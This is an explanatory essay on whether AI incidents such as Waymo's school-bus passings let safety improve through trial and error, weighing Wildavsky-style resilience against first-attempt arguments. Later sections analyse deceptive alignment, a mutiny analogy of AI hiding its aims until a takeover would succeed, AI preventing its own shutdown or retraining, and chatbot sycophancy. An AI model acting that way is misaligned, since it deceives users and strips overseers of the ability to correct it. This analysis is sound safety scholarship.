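# Whether AI incidents give enough signal for safety practices to improve by trial and error

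## AI incidents and how failures are supposed to improve safety

An AI incident is an event in which an artificial intelligence system caused or contributed to harm, such as a driverless car killing a pedestrian or police arresting an innocent person based on a face-recognition match. Some definitions also include events that nearly caused harm. The editors of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of such events, argue by analogy with transport that developers who can look up past failures may avoid repeating them.

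The idea that AI incidents can improve safety assumes a learning loop with five steps. A failure occurs, someone detects it, someone explains it, engineers correct it, and the correction spreads everywhere else the same failure could happen. Aviation and other industries owe much of their safety to this loop. Researchers disagree about how well it works for AI, especially for the most damaging failures, because these might happen without a milder version beforehand or go unnoticed.

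### A fault in a robotaxi

Drivers in the United States must generally stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm, a hinged sign on the side of the bus, is extended. In the autumn of 2025, driverless taxis owned by Waymo, an Alphabet subsidiary, began driving past buses showing these signals.

Waymo described the fault in a filing to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American vehicle safety regulator, which published it as *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars' software had long included a feature that keeps them from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus could register itself as being in the bus's way, and it would then drive on while the stop arm was still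 out. The feature had not produced this behaviour before August, so earlier driving could not have revealed the problem. The loop can fail to start when a flaw has not yet caused a failure, because there is nothing to detect.

The first event that Waymo later traced to the fault took place on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then carried on. Waymo's own monitoring detected it. The regulator, NHTSA, opened its investigation in October after a media report of a Waymo car passing a bus in Atlanta, also on 22 September. School districts found many more cases with cameras mounted on their buses, but not every school system has those cameras (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2025), so some passings around Atlanta may have gone unrecorded. Gaps in automatic detection are common elsewhere too. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) cites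 an analysis of failures in cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the cases.

In October Waymo's engineers looked into the rising rate of passings and quickly identified the change in prediction as the cause, but it was not the only one. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes a case involving human error. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped correctly for a school bus and sent a query to a remote human assistant in Michigan, asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles passed the same bus during the same stop. Repairing the software's priorities would not prevent a person from giving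 a wrong answer. The safety researcher Phil Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expects the board's full explanation to take 12 to 24 months. Waymo's August and November 2025 releases were eleven weeks apart, so the final report may well describe software that is no longer in use.

On 30 October a Waymo safety committee decided to release a fix ahead of schedule, and the fix reached all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November. A week later Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, emailed the company about a complaint from the Austin school district, which had documented 19 passings. In the email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025), she asked whether Waymo had stopped driving at school pick-up times, as the district wanted, and whether it had a fix and planned a recall. On 2 December Waymo decided to recall 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the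 new software.

Formally, the failure had led to a fix, but the school district called the updates "clearly not working as intended" in a letter quoted in Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles in November 2026 because most of the passings it knew of had happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. The inquiry is not a finding that the fix failed, and Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Even so, a fix that only partly works can interrupt learning from failures, because the people responsible may stop looking for remaining problems.

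Waymo owns every affected car, so it could easily update all of them in under two weeks, without having to persuade owners to visit a garage. Other companies' cars run different software, so the update does not improve them. The safety board intends to issue recommendations that could help other companies learn from the failure, but not until it has finished its investigation.

### Incidents, near misses, hazards and precursors

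Waymo reported no collision from the software fault, so whether the passings were "AI incidents" depends on the definition used. Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus on a definition as of July 2025.

The AI Incident Database has the broadest of the well-known definitions of an AI incident: "an alleged harm or near harm event" to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Uber's self-driving cars running red lights, which counts as an incident even if nobody is hit.

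The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body whose definitions many governments borrow, defines AI incidents differently. Its paper *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) counts an event as an incident only if the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" actual harm. The harm may be an injury, a disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of human rights or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm but has not is an AI hazard, a category that includes near misses.

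European law sets an even higher threshold for reporting. *Article 73* of the EU AI Act requires a report only for a "serious incident", such as a death, serious harm to someone's health, or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, so it does not cover near misses.

The Austin passings show how much the number of incidents depends on the definition. The school district counted 19. The AI Incident Database has a single entry for them, *Incident 1300*, because its editors group repeated failures of one system. Under the OECD's definition, all 19 are hazards and none are incidents. Had they happened in Europe, none would have been serious incidents under the AI Act either. In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, and the child reported minor injuries, according to the NTSB. That is an incident under the OECD's definition,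 since someone was hurt, but minor injuries do not meet the AI Act's threshold for serious harm to health.

Defining incidents by actual harm is reasonable in a law that imposes duties and penalties, because such a law needs a clear trigger and actual harm is easier to establish than a near miss. But this definition omits faults that people could learn from before anyone is hurt, such as the school-bus fault, which would not have counted until a car hit a child.

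A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. A hazard is a broader category that also covers standing conditions in which nothing has happened yet, such as an unnoticed flaw in a new release. A precursor is a smaller failure that shares part of the causal chain of a larger one. Precursors are classified by cause rather than outcome, so an event that causes minor injuries can be a precursor, and a near miss is not always one.

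It is debatable whether the school-bus passings were precursors of a fatal collision. Cars are supposed to stop for a school bus, and a self-driving car that fails to stop should still brake when its sensors detect a child stepping out from behind the bus. The software fault removed the first protection, but Waymo maintains in its filing that the second "remained fully functional" throughout. If that is right, the passings involved only one of the two failures that lead to a death, and a long run of them without a collision is to be expected, but if the braking is less reliable than Waymo thinks, the absence of a collision was luck.

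### Improvement by selection

Waymo's engineers found a cause of failure and removed it. Practices can also improve through selection, in which people keep the practices that avoid failure and drop the rest, even if nobody understands why they work. Selection depends on different conditions than finding and removing a cause does.

For trial and error to improve safety, developers' practices have to differ. If every developer tests its systems in the same way, a failure may show that the method is poor, but no developer will be using a better one that the others could adopt. A company that cuts corners must also fare worse than a careful one, through accidents, lost customers, fines or lawsuits, and soon enough for somebody to connect the loss with the corner-cutting. If outsiders bear the harm, or if it arrives years later, the careless company may do better in the meantime, and competition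 then favours carelessness. Finally, others must be able to see and copy what the safer company does, which trade secrecy can prevent.

The second condition is hard to meet when failures are rare. Suppose two companies each use their systems 1,000 times, and one has a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000 while the other has a rate of 2 in 10,000. There is about a 74% chance that neither has a single failure, so a customer or regulator who rewards good records will usually reward both companies equally. After 100,000 uses each, the expected numbers of failures are 10 and 20, and the difference will usually show. Selection therefore takes much longer to work on rare failures than on common ones.

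### Counts, rates and expected harm

Austin's school district recorded 19 cases of Waymo vehicles illegally passing stopped school buses by late November 2025. It also recorded thousands of violations that school year, the vast majority by human drivers, according to the trade publication School Bus Fleet. Drivers nationwide illegally pass stopped school buses an estimated 42 million times a year, according to a survey-based figure that Education Week (2026) cites from the association of state directors of pupil transport.

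Incident counts alone can't establish whether Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers, who are far more numerous and meet far more school buses. The comparison also requires the missing data on exposure, which is how much a system is used, measured in miles driven, runs completed, messages answered or, in this case, stopped school buses encountered. An incident rate is the number of incidents divided by the exposure. Suppose, with invented figures, that robotaxis commit 20 violations in 10,000 encounters while human drivers commit 5,000 in five million. Human drivers would have 250 times as many violations, but the robotaxis' rate would be double, at 2 per 1,000 encounters against 1 per 1,000.

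In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus, a figure needed to calculate the incident rate. It also asked how the company had first learned of each incident, because a count that depends on bus cameras will be too low wherever buses have none. Outsiders still cannot calculate the rate from the public summary of NHTSA's 2026 inquiry, because the agency withheld even the total number of incidents, as Bot Mutiny noted. Public databases of AI incidents also mostly lack exposure figures.

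A rate leaves out how bad each incident is. That is severity, and the three quantities combine simply:

expected harm = exposure × incident rate × average severity

In the invented example, 10,000 encounters at 2 violations per 1,000 give 20 violations. If one violation in 1,000 injures a child, the expected number of injuries is 0.02. According to a headline in Claims Journal, Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet to 20,000 cars. With five times the encounters and nothing else changed, expected injuries in the example would rise to 0.1, and the violation rate would have to fall by four-fifths to bring them back to 0.02. Chatbots are an extreme case. Paeth and colleagues observe that with millions of users each month, even a small probability of a false output can affect thousands of people. A developer can therefore make its product safer per use while the total harm goes up.

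Severity is the most problematic of the three, because the average severity of past incidents is a poor guide if most of the harm will come from a few extreme events that have not happened yet.

### The question in testable form

Waymo took 56 days to get from the first known passing to the end of the November rollout, and police issued at least 12 citations for the fault in that time. Waymo then had to repeat the process for causes that the first round had missed. These repeated failures were tolerable because a passing without a collision does little harm, so a company can learn from several of them.

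For any kind of failure, one can try to estimate how long a correction will take, how soon the next failure of that kind will come, and how much harm it will do. Learning from failures in use is a reasonable way to make a system safe only if the correction arrives before the next failure or the next failure would do tolerable harm. The question for AI is which kinds of failure meet at least one of these conditions.

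Those who hold the trial-and-error view think failures in use are frequent and mild enough that developers can learn from them and make AI safer. Those who hold the no-warning view think the failures that matter most give no usable warning and leave no chance to try again. Those who hold the deliberate-testing view think developers learn too little from accidents alone, but that tests and near-miss reports can supply the missing signal.

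## The case that safety improves through use, failure and repair

The trial-and-error view predates today's AI. Its best-known advocate was Aaron Wildavsky, an American political scientist who studied how societies handle the dangers of nuclear power, chemicals and medicines. In April 1979, days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, he wrote a letter to the magazine *American Scientist*. He thought critics of nuclear power were demanding a guarantee against accidents before anyone tried anything new. Wildavsky replied in *Trial Without Error* (1979) that the steam engine would never have met that demand.

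He argues that the first models of a machine are rarely reliable. People use them and run into faults, engineers remove the faults, and the next generation starts from a better design. He therefore calls safety a "dynamic product of learning from error over time". If a government permits fewer trials, engineers find and fix fewer faults. Proving in advance that no harm will occur is also extremely expensive, because it means ruling out one imagined accident after another.

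Wildavsky developed this into a general theory in *Searching for Safety* (1988), which compares anticipation, or predicting and preventing dangers before they do damage, with resilience, or coping with dangers after they appear and learning from them. *Carrying the Fire*, an essay on the book, uses medicines as an example. Forbidding a drug until its maker has proved it safe is anticipation, while having an industry that can develop new drugs for new diseases is a form of resilience. Trial and error belongs with resilience because it means accepting small dangers to avoid or lessen larger ones. Under the opposite policy, which Wildavsky calls "trial without error", people lose the chance to learn from small failures.

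Wildavsky thought resilience, the ability to recover from harm, was usually better than prevention because it requires less foresight. To prevent a harm, people must know what it will be, how likely it is and what remedy works, whereas recovery depends on general resources such as knowledge, wealth and good organisation, which are useful against dangers nobody predicted, as Wildavsky and Wildavsky explain in *Risk and Safety*. Wildavsky also argued that prevention can backfire, according to a summary on Contemporary Thinkers, a website on political writers. If regulators ban a slightly toxic chemical with a long record of use, manufacturers may replace it with one that scientists know much less about.

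Wildavsky also wanted many people to try different things. In the 1979 letter he warned that large organisations tend to respond to risk in one uniform way, so when something unexpected happens, they can all be wrong at the same time. He said he would want to limit nuclear power if it looked likely to dominate the energy industry.

In *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, the sociologist James Short (1990) thought Wildavsky had taken a sound idea too far. Wildavsky reasoned that because society keeps getting safer while new hazards keep arriving, the safety benefits of new things must outweigh their dangers. Short answered that many "new" hazards are old ones that scientists have only recently discovered, and that governments helped make people healthier by monitoring public health, which is partly anticipation. He also objected that the people harmed by an error are often not those who benefit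 from the trial. These objections weaken the claim that resilience is nearly always better than anticipation, but not the more modest claim that failures teach engineers things they would not otherwise learn.

### When Wildavsky favoured prevention

Wildavsky allowed exceptions, which he described differently over time. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) imagined a society so precarious that the slightest error could spread and cause a catastrophe. Such a society would need to anticipate "difficulties from which we could not recover". In the 1979 letter he proposed guarding against only the "most likely or most dangerous" evils and dealing with the rest as they came. By 1988 his test was mainly about knowledge. According to Short, Wildavsky preferred anticipation in the book only when people could both predict what would change and know what to do about it. If they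 had only one of these, he leaned towards resilience, because a misguided precaution may do more harm than good.

These tests lead to the same conclusion about a large harm that experts can foresee and know how to prevent. For a harm that would be irrecoverable but that nobody understands well, the 1978 test supports prevention, while the 1988 test mostly does not. Both sides of the AI debate can quote Wildavsky because an AI catastrophe, if one is possible, currently belongs in this second category. Researchers agree on neither its probability nor a remedy.

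Other writers on risk have not settled the matter. Katzman's review of *Searching for Safety* (1988) recommends anticipation for familiar technologies whose failures are not catastrophic, and suggests that resilience may be more cost-effective for unfamiliar ones. This advice does not cover familiar technologies that could fail catastrophically. *Risk and resilience for unknown, unquantifiable, systemic, and unlikely/catastrophic threats* (Baum, 2015) compared resilience with conventional risk analysis and found them about equally suitable for such threats.

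### Iterative deployment

Some writers apply Wildavsky directly to AI. Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022) quotes him in urging policymakers not to try to resolve every hypothetical worst case in advance. AEI, an American think tank, draws on him to argue that AI safety "has to be searched for" and that open-source AI is central to that search. Open release allows many people to find faults, but it also makes them harder to repair, because a developer cannot recall a model that others have already downloaded.

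OpenAI reached a similar position from its own experience. *How we think about safety and alignment*, its 2025 statement, describes two ways AI might develop. If progress is discontinuous, systems have little effect until one suddenly becomes powerful enough to change the world. Developers can only practice for that moment by treating today's systems with more caution than they seem to need, as OpenAI did in 2019 when it initially withheld GPT-2, a text generator, for fear of misuse. If progress is continuous, each system is only somewhat more useful than the last, and developers can make the next one safe by learning from the current one.

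OpenAI now believes that AI progress is continuous. It releases AI systems in steps, which it calls iterative deployment, so that it can learn from each release what to fix before the next. It expects this to give society time to adapt too.

OpenAI cautioned that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones, and that the possible harms extend to an irrecoverable loss of human thriving. If a model's risks became unacceptable, the company might test it only in secure settings, restrict it to trusted users, or release tools the model had developed rather than the model itself.

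Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its history. He argued that the statement nudged OpenAI towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. His complaint concerns the burden of proof. Even a company that sincerely intends to learn from each release must decide how much doubt should delay one, and the idea of iterative deployment does not settle that question.

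OpenAI restated the doctrine in July 2026, after limited internal use of a model exposed failures that tests had missed and the company paused access to it. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) argues that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so developers should start with limited, closely monitored use and keep the ability to pause or roll back. In 2025 OpenAI had mostly described learning from the public's use of its products, but this model was first tried inside the company, before wider access. That is closer to Wildavsky's idea of courting small dangers, because the developer deliberately keeps the trial small. OpenAI also conceded that as AI systems take on longer tasks, the failures that tests miss may have greater consequences.

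### Resilience to AI failures

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar conclusion in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, though they accept that AI methods may improve suddenly. They expect the effects to arrive over decades because organisations are slow to change and regulators demand evidence where mistakes could have serious consequences. Society would then have time to find a system's faults before depending on it. One of their examples is the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden stock market plunge in which automated trading probably played a part. Regulators afterwards introduced new curbs, such as automatic halts in trading.

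Slow adoption by organisations protects only against harm that comes from widespread use of AI. It would not prevent harm from a system that did serious damage while its developer was still building or testing it. Narayanan and Kapoor think most of the risk comes from widespread use rather than development.

They doubt that anyone can identify most AI risks before deployment, so they want governments to concentrate on resilience. They use the word more broadly than Wildavsky did, to include preparations made before any harm occurs. They argue that early-warning systems, mandatory reporting of adverse events and protection for whistleblowers would help however AI turns out. They also favour open model releases and a variety of regulators, partly because a flaw in a single dominant model would affect every application that relies on it, but they acknowledge that both measures could make a superintelligent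 AI harder to control. A follow-up essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, presents investment in resilience as a less restrictive alternative to limiting what companies may release.

By November 2026, the case for resilience relied less on AI being weak. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. They call resilience the most neglected defence and say it "must become central". They see alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as intended, as only one part of a larger portfolio. If powerful models are widely available, one careful developer cannot prevent every dangerous use, so hospitals, banks and software companies will need their own defences.

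### Real failures supply missing detail

Iterative deployment and resilience both depend on use revealing things that theory and testing do not. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a tool from the medical software company Epic that predicted which hospital patients had sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own validation, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Its predictions relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a treatment for sepsis. The test records included these prescriptions, but a doctor who still needed a warning would not yet have written one.

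Narayanan and Kapoor also cite Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, which behaved erratically in long conversations because its developers had evidently not expected people to continue past a few turns. This is weaker evidence for learning from use, because a tester who kept talking would probably have found the problem. They describe such failures as extremely obvious in hindsight. Real use has a clearer advantage over laboratory testing when a failure depends on how thousands of people respond to a system, because laboratory tests don't include those people.

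Even then, use does not guarantee learning. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast transport with social media. After a vehicle crash, investigators can usually trace the harm to a product, and its maker's reputation suffers immediately. Although billions of people have used social media for years, researchers still dispute which social harms come from the algorithms that choose what people see, and regulators have been slow to act.

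### Weaker systems fail visibly first

In a well-known thought experiment, an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible takes the goal literally, gains control of the world's resources and turns them all into paperclips. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that nobody would give such a system that much power without first trying it on smaller jobs. For example, a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible might take the order literally and ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips. Its owners would then shut it down and redesign it. Systems that interpret commands too literally "would fail these earlier tests" long before anyone trusted them with important decisions.

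The argument works best if both the ability of AI systems and the authority people give them increase in steps. A company that connects a new system to its bank accounts and servers on the first day hasn't tried it on small jobs first. Shutting down every system that fails visibly may leave systems that are safe, or systems that merely avoid failing where people can see.

Narayanan and Kapoor call that second possibility deceptive alignment, where a system behaves well during testing and harmfully once it has enough power. They consider it an important but ordinary engineering problem, since developers can examine a system's internal workings and better AI also helps them detect deception. Proponents of the no-warning view reply that lessons from weak systems may not transfer to strong ones, and OpenAI partly concedes this by calling such lessons "not definitive".

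### Uneven abilities make partial failures likely

An AI system may do very well at one task and poorly at another that seems no harder. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between tasks with easily verified results, where AI has improved rapidly, and open-ended tasks. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. If causing a disaster requires many different abilities, a system with such uneven abilities will probably fail partway through, and people may notice the attempt.

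Suppose, with invented figures, that a harmful plan has ten steps, all of which must succeed. A system succeeds at each of nine of them 90% of the time, but at the tenth only 20% of the time. If the steps are independent, it completes the plan in about 8% of attempts (0.9⁹ × 0.2), so on average about twelve attempts fail before one succeeds. If its success rate on the tenth step rises to 90%, the average falls to about two, so this one improvement would remove most of the warnings that failed attempts provide.

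The number of warnings also depends on where the system is weak. If it fails at the first step of a harmful plan, there may be nothing to notice, and if it can tell that the plan will fail, it may wait. Some harmful plans may not need open-ended skills. Success at breaking into a computer, for instance, is easy to verify, which makes it the kind of task at which AI has been improving fastest.

### Premises to test

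All three arguments assume that people will still be able to respond after early failures. Their other premises differ, so one argument can fail while the others hold. For example, if AI systems could hide their aims, the expectation that weak systems fail visibly would be much less reassuring, but hospitals could still learn from a bad sepsis tool.

| Argument | What it needs to be true | Evidence that would count against it |
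|---|---|---|
| Real failures supply missing detail | People detect the failure and can trace its cause; testing would not have revealed it sooner at lower cost; the lesson applies to the next system | Failures that stay hidden or unexplained, or that a simple test would have caught |
| Weaker systems fail visibly first | Ability or authority grows in steps; weak and strong systems fail for related reasons; systems do not behave well only while weak or watched; organisations withhold authority after a bad trial | Serious failures with no milder version beforehand, or systems that behave differently under observation |
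| Uneven abilities make partial failures likely | Great harm requires something AI does badly; systems try before they can succeed; failed attempts leave recognisable traces; the weakness lasts long enough for people to respond | Serious harm that needs only the abilities AI already has, or a weakness that disappears within one release |

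## The case that the worst failures leave no second attempt

The no-warning view starts from disasters that would leave nobody able to respond. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), calls a threat existential if it could wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. People learned to cope with epidemics, poisonous foods, car crashes and wars by living through many of them, with survivors able to change what they did each time. An existential catastrophe would leave no survivors, or none able to recover what they had lost. Bostrom therefore considers it "unworkable" to wait for such a disaster, limit the damage and learn from it.

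Existential disasters leave no second attempt almost by definition, because Bostrom counts a disaster as existential only if humanity cannot recover. People can still dispute how much they could learn beforehand, from smaller events or from theory. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, some scientists worried that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Nobody could safely find out by trying, so Robert Oppenheimer, the bomb project's scientific leader, ordered a study of the question. Physicists now know it could not have happened. The project's physicists could calculate instead of experimenting because they had a good theory of nuclear reactions. AI developers have no comparable theory of how a very capable system will behave.

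In a later paper, *Existential Risk* (2013), Bostrom calls getting precautions right the first time "a tall order", which few institutions could manage consistently. A clumsy attempt might increase the danger, for example if leaders used a speculative threat to justify aggression or restrict the liberties that keep a society sane. So even if trial and error cannot prevent an existential catastrophe, it doesn't follow that a particular precaution will.

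### Irreversible failures, missing precursors and misread precursors

People who warn that AI may allow no second chance can mean that a failure would be irreversible, that no precursors would come before it, or that people would misread the precursors.

An asteroid strike that ended human life would be irreversible, but Bostrom notes that smaller meteor impacts help scientists estimate the probability of a larger one. He thinks most serious existential risks have no such precedent. The Waymo school-bus fault also had no precursor, but engineers could still repair it after the cars first passed school buses.

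Before the German invasion of 1940, French leaders misread the evidence about where an attack might come. France had built the Maginot Line, a chain of forts along much of its border, partly on the lessons of the First World War. The French left gaps, including one at the Ardennes forest, which they thought an army would cross slowly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), points out that French leaders had ignored war games suggesting that Germany might come that way. Germany attacked through the forest, and France fell.

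People can learn to prevent an irreversible failure if milder failures come first and engineers understand them well enough to remove the cause. They can also learn from a failure that had no precursors, provided they survive it. The no-warning view therefore requires a failure that is irreversible and whose precursors are either missing or misread. Better investigation would help only if the precursors exist and are being misread.

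### The first-attempt argument

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make the best-known version of this case in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that humans would by default lose control of any superhuman AI they built, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). The book's online *Resources for Chapter 10* describe the challenge as getting useful work from an artificial superintelligence reliably and without catastrophe.

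In *AGI Ruin* (2022), an earlier list of reasons for pessimism, Yudkowsky doubts that current methods could produce a powerful system that merely refrains from killing everyone. He does not demand mathematical proof of safety or an AI that shares human values exactly.

The argument about first attempts has four steps:

1. At some level of ability, AI systems could defeat humanity if they tried.
2. Developers can safely experiment only on systems below that level.
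3. Systems above that level are in a different situation, and may behave differently because of it.
4. Developers must therefore rely on their methods in conditions where they have never tested them, and if the methods fail badly enough, nobody will be left to improve them.

Yudkowsky compares testing an AI while it is weak to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether they can be trusted with a billion. The test would be poor even if the borrower stayed the same, because a dishonest person can see that ten dollars is not worth stealing and a billion is. Similarly, a weak AI that reasons correctly will conclude that it cannot win, so its good behaviour reveals little about what it would do if it could win.

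He also draws on space probes, which engineers cannot visit to repair. NASA launched the Mars Observer in 1992 at a cost of $813 million and lost contact three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that propellant vapours leaked past a valve, collected in the fuel lines during eleven months of weightlessness, and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had flown earlier probes and knew the relevant physics, but no test on Earth could have reproduced those eleven months. Yudkowsky grants that the probe would have failed sooner without the earlier experience, but that experience did not prevent the loss.

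A failure can also destroy the means of repairing it, as happened with the Viking 1 lander, which received software updates by radio. In November 1982, after six years on Mars, an update meant to protect its battery accidentally overwrote the software that pointed its antenna. The lander could no longer receive a correction, and NASA never regained contact. Waymo could send its cars a second release because the faulty one had not disabled the update system. AI developers similarly rely on being able to shut a system down and retrain it, and a sufficiently capable misaligned system might deliberately prevent both.

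These examples show that testing and repair can fail, but not that first attempts usually do. Yudkowsky says that space probes succeed more often than not. He attributes this to engineers taking on only projects that established science strongly implies will work. He says the same engineers would refuse to make a contagious virus that reverses ageing, because nobody has a good enough theory of how it would work. He thinks superintelligence is more like the virus than the probe. Much of his pessimism therefore comes from how little anyone understands AI, and a better understanding would improve the odds even if there were still only one attempt.

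A review in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, considers the book's thesis unproven. It lists three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares do not settle: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. Incidents and experiments with today's AI could help answer the third question, and perhaps the first.

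### Why a warning might teach the wrong lesson

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), from their book's online supplement, that a superintelligence would not make a clumsy takeover attempt that left people time to stop it. Any warning shot would therefore almost have to come from a much weaker system. They also doubt that the damage AI does will grow in proportion to its ability. An AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence would not destroy a tenth of the planet, so systems weak enough to be safe may never do anything unmistakably alarming.

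If a weaker system caused a disaster, people might conclude that they needed a stronger one. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a terrorist who uses AI to make a biological weapon. AI companies could respond that the real danger was misuse, and that they must hurry to build an AI that can defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the system into helping, the companies could say that a more intelligent one would have noticed and refused.

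Neither response would be absurd. A more capable system might be harder to trick, so increasing its capability could be the right correction for that incident. But the correction would leave open whether a more capable system might pursue harmful aims of its own. To learn about that from the incident, people would need to distinguish an AI that obeyed the wrong person from one that acted against everyone's wishes.

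Another difficulty is finding the cause of a failure. When fire killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1 during a launch rehearsal in 1967, NASA's engineers understood every component of the spacecraft. They concluded that a damaged wire near a leaking coolant line had probably started the fire, and that flammable materials and a pure oxygen atmosphere had made it worse. Six of the seven later Apollo missions that attempted a Moon landing succeeded. Yudkowsky and Soares say that AI companies, by contrast, retrain a misbehaving system until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out exactly what went wrong inside it. Their example is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter and agree with its users. It was still a problem in August 2025, months after several high-profile cases in which users had developed psychosis or killed themselves.

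Yudkowsky and Soares's contrast is too sharp for some AI failures. Knowing that Epic's sepsis tool relied on antibiotic prescriptions is useful even without a full account of the tool's internal workings. Their point applies better to failures that arise from a system's aims, because retraining could change its visible behaviour without changing those aims.

They still think warning shots could be useful. They want governments and researchers to prepare for them now, because a public that already understands the danger of superintelligence is more likely to interpret a smaller disaster correctly.

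### The mutiny analogy

Even a system with limited abilities might give no warning before acting against its developers if it could judge its chances of success. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, compares the developers of such a system to a ship's captain who suspects his crew. Sailors planning a mutiny keep quiet until enough of the crew has turned against the captain to win, so he sees nothing until they seize the ship, even though their strength and discontent may have grown slowly.

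Kokotajlo distinguishes three abilities: taking over the world, deceiving people, and knowing whether a takeover would succeed. If AI systems become good at deception and at judging their chances before they become able to take over, they will not try until they are likely to succeed. The first attempt anyone sees may then succeed.

How likely a first attempt is to fail, and so serve as a warning, depends heavily on how well the system judges its chances. Suppose it acts only when it estimates at least a 90% chance of success (the figures here are invented). If its estimates are accurate, at most one first attempt in ten would fail. If it is overconfident, and the attempts it rates at 90% succeed only 30% of the time, seven in ten of those would fail.

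Real mutineers can also be found out. One impatient sailor may act too soon, or a loyal one may tell the captain. A sailor who expects to be dismissed at the next port may prefer a poor chance now to none later, and an AI system that expects its developers to replace it could reason similarly. The analogy is strongest if all the systems with harmful aims can wait without losing their chance, or can coordinate without anyone noticing.

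A researcher who debated the analogy with Kokotajlo accepted that a successful takeover might come without a failed one first, but thought lesser misbehaviour would still provide warnings, because human deceivers often get caught. Assuming gradual progress and that developers had not yet solved the problem, his rough personal guesses were a 20% chance that an AI would try and fail to take over the world, a 60% chance that a deliberate act by an AI would cause major damage and make huge news, and a 90% chance that an AI would do something comparable to a crime such as embezzlement.

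He and Kokotajlo therefore disagreed more about what the milder warnings would achieve than about whether there would be warnings. He expected them to make institutions much more careful, while Kokotajlo expected only a moderate increase in caution.

### Christiano's reply

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano shares much of this pessimism. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a response to *AGI Ruin*, he accepts that humanity must get alignment right on the first critical try, and that a catastrophe could look like an abrupt coup. But he argues that people can learn about alignment before then, because researchers can build small models of alignment failures, try remedies, and test how well they understand a system's internals. He says Yudkowsky often treats the need to succeed the first time as if it meant that earlier experiments were uninformative.

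In a 2026 essay, Yudkowsky says that people can learn from weaker systems, but not enough to make the first attempt on a stronger one safe. The remaining disagreement is about how much of what they learn will transfer to stronger systems.

Christiano expects a good deal to transfer from weaker systems to stronger ones, because developers can keep training a system as its intelligence gradually increases. They don't have to rely on training done when it was much less intelligent. He rejects the premise that the dangerous systems will differ drastically from the last ones developers could safely study. He also expects AI to speed up alignment research substantially before it becomes catastrophically dangerous, so researchers may have better tools by the time they need them.

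A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay suggested that pessimists think a single important difference between weak and strong systems would probably be fatal, while optimists think each difference is less likely to matter or that it would take more of them. Small disagreements about the risk from each difference add up. Suppose strong systems differ from weak ones in twenty ways, each with an independent 5% chance of ruining a safety method. The method would survive all twenty with a probability of about 36% (0.95²⁰). If each had a 1% chance, the probability would be about 82%. Nobody has measurements to show which figure is closer for AI.

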